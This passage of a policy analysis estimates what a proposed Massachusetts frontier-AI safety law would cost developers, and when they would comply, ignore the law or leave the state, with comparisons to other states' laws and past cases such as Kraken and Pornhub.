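| Evaluators' fees | 12 people × 8 weeks × $10,000 | $0.96 million |
| Developer's staff | 20 people × 3 weeks × $20,000 | $1.2 million |
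| Computing power | Assumed | $2 million |
| One evaluation | Sum of the above | $4.16 million |
| Four evaluations | 4 × $4.16 million | $16.64 million |
| Yearly audit | Assumed | $1 million |
| Staff for risk reports and other duties | 5 people × $400,000 | $2 million |
| Total | | $19.64 million |

The total is close to the example's $20 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than three hours. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, 30 times the estimated annual cost of compliance.

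The cost could easily be higher, because several developers may need the same few qualified evaluators at once, which would push up fees. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites projections that the number of models above the legal training threshold will rise to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Massachusetts requires evaluations per developer, not per model, so demand for evaluators will still grow, but it should grow more slowly than the number of models.

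Other parts of the Massachusetts Senate text could lower the cost. A developer may divide an evaluation among specialist firms, such as one for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks. The attorney general would also have to arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators if legislators provide the money. Illinois instead charges developers a share of its agency's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

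One state's law also accounts for only part of what a company spends on safety. A developer that already lets outsiders test its models has done some of the work, so the evaluations might add $5 million a year to Anthropic's costs and $20 million to those of a rival that gives evaluators less access.

### Smaller developers would leave sooner

The duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, far below what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A developer just above the threshold, with all its sales in the United States and the same 40 percent margin, would have $200 million in profit before fixed costs. Its Massachusetts customers would account for $5 million of that profit. If the evaluations cost $20 million, leaving the state would be much cheaper than complying, and it would still be cheaper if they cost $10 million.

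If the state accounts for 2.5 percent of a developer's US business and compliance costs $20 million, the developer needs about $800 million in US profit before fixed costs, or $2 billion in US revenue, to make staying worthwhile. The law's revenue threshold counts worldwide revenue, so a foreign company could be well above it with few American customers, and such a company would be the most likely to leave.

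Massachusetts could reduce the problem by raising the threshold, asking smaller developers for fewer evaluations or paying part of the cost. Pooled funding would help most, because a $10 million subsidy makes no difference to a company the size of OpenAI but could keep a small developer in the state.

### When ignoring the law is cheapest

A developer that published nothing and let no evaluators in would save about $20 million a year. The developer in the earlier example, which failed to publish seven documents, would owe at most $19 million under the penalty caps in the Senate text. If it had an even chance of paying that, its expected penalty would be $9.5 million, less than half the cost of complying.

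Skipping only the evaluations looks cheaper still, because the state could probably penalize only the missing links to the evaluators' reports. The developer would save more than $16 million. The maximum penalty for four missing links would be $10 million, an expected cost of $5 million if the state had an even chance of winning. At those odds, the penalty for each missed evaluation would have to be about $8.3 million to remove the incentive to skip them.

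Illinois's filing rule has a similar weakness. Its penalty, like New York's, is $1,000 a day plus the developer's unpaid share of the agency's costs. The daily fines come to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

Breaking the law has costs beyond its fines, however. A court order to let evaluators in would end the saving from refusing them, and defying the order could bring growing fines for contempt. A developer also sells to banks, hospitals and governments, which may not want a supplier that openly breaks a safety law. Anthropic warned investors that actions by the federal government could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, and a public dispute with a state attorney general could have a similar effect.

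California's experience is only weak evidence that these other costs matter. The major developers obeyed its law despite the low fines, but they had to change little to comply. A developer that had to pay $20 million a year and hand critics a damaging report would be more tempted not to comply.

### Testing spreads further than delay

Massachusetts can prompt an evaluation that informs the whole country, but it has much less control over release dates elsewhere. A wait in Massachusetts is likely to delay the national release only if it is very short. Suppose a separate launch for one state costs $10 million in software changes, customer support and lost goodwill. Each day of holding the model back in the other 49 states costs the company about $4.9 million. The company would delay the launch everywhere for one or two days, but if the wait were longer, it would launch in the other states first.

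A long delay therefore mostly hurts the state's own residents. A 30-day wait costs the company only $3.75 million there, but it might leave a Massachusetts hospital without a better tool for finding flaws in its software while hospitals in Connecticut already have it. The company's comparison doesn't include that harm, and legislators would have to weigh it themselves.

### States acting together

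When several states pass the same rule, a company loses more by leaving all of them but may not have to pay more to comply. California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts together account for about 29 percent of the US economy. Leaving all four would cost the company in the example about $2.9 billion a year. If the states shared one set of evaluations and imposed the same 30-day wait, a staggered release would cost it $63 million. With four separate sets of evaluations, the cost would still be only about $123 million.

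Crowell & Moring thinks the requirements in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough for one compliance program to cover all three, and calls the result "essentially a national framework". Developers would have to add the Massachusetts evaluations to that program, though the state's yearly audit overlaps with the one Illinois will require from 2028.

Small states gain the most from joining other states. If Vermont acted alone, leaving would cost the company $16 million and complying would cost a little over $20 million, so the company would leave. If ten states of that size shared one rule, leaving all ten would cost $160 million and complying would cost about $22 million.

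Fear that other states will copy a law gives developers a reason to withdraw. That reason is strongest when one state has acted and others are still deciding, because a departure could then change the most votes. Once many states have the rule, withdrawing can prevent little, and leaving them all is very expensive. The first state to require evaluations therefore runs the greatest risk of losing a developer. Massachusetts could lower that risk by agreeing with another state beforehand to accept the same reports.

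### Checking the formulas against earlier cases

Kraken's departure from New York in 2015 fits the comparison between the costs of withdrawal and compliance fairly well, because the company had few clients there over whom to spread the cost of a license. Its chief executive gave the same reason for leaving. This is not a strict test, because Kraken never published its profit per client.

The formulas explain the following years less well. Kraken grew much larger, which should have made New York worth the cost of a license, but it stayed out of the state. One explanation is that F grew too, because New York requires approval for materially new products and Kraken had come to offer hundreds of digital assets. If every new product needs approval, the cost of compliance rises with the number of products and isn't really fixed. The same would be true under an AI law that required a separate approval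 for each model.

Aylo blocked Pornhub in Texas, although the basic formulas predict that it would stay in such a large market. The formulas leave out customers who refuse an age check. If the company loses a share v of its profit in the state by complying and a share w by blocking, complying costs F + svΠ and blocking costs swΠ. Both costs now grow with the state's size, so the company leaves if v is clearly larger than w, even in Texas.

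Pornhub's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after it began checking ages, while viewing time fell by 54 percent in the states it blocked. The Louisiana figure overstates the lost profit, because some people there probably used a VPN to avoid the check, and the company would have counted them as visitors from another state. If 46 percent of the missing visitors did so, the true loss was only 43 percent, and complying was cheaper than blocking, before counting the cost of the checks. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, may therefore have blocked states partly because of G, hoping to push legislators toward age checks on phones.

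The formulas best fit the case of Vermont's food labels, where they can explain why some products stayed and others left. To illustrate with invented dollar amounts, suppose changing one label costs $5,000. A cereal that earns $50 million a year nationally earns $100,000 in Vermont, which has 0.2 percent of the market, so its maker changes the label. A slow-selling sauce that earns $500,000 nationally earns only $1,000 there, so its maker stops shipping it to the state. In 2016, the largest food companies did relabel their main products, while some slower-selling ones left Vermont.
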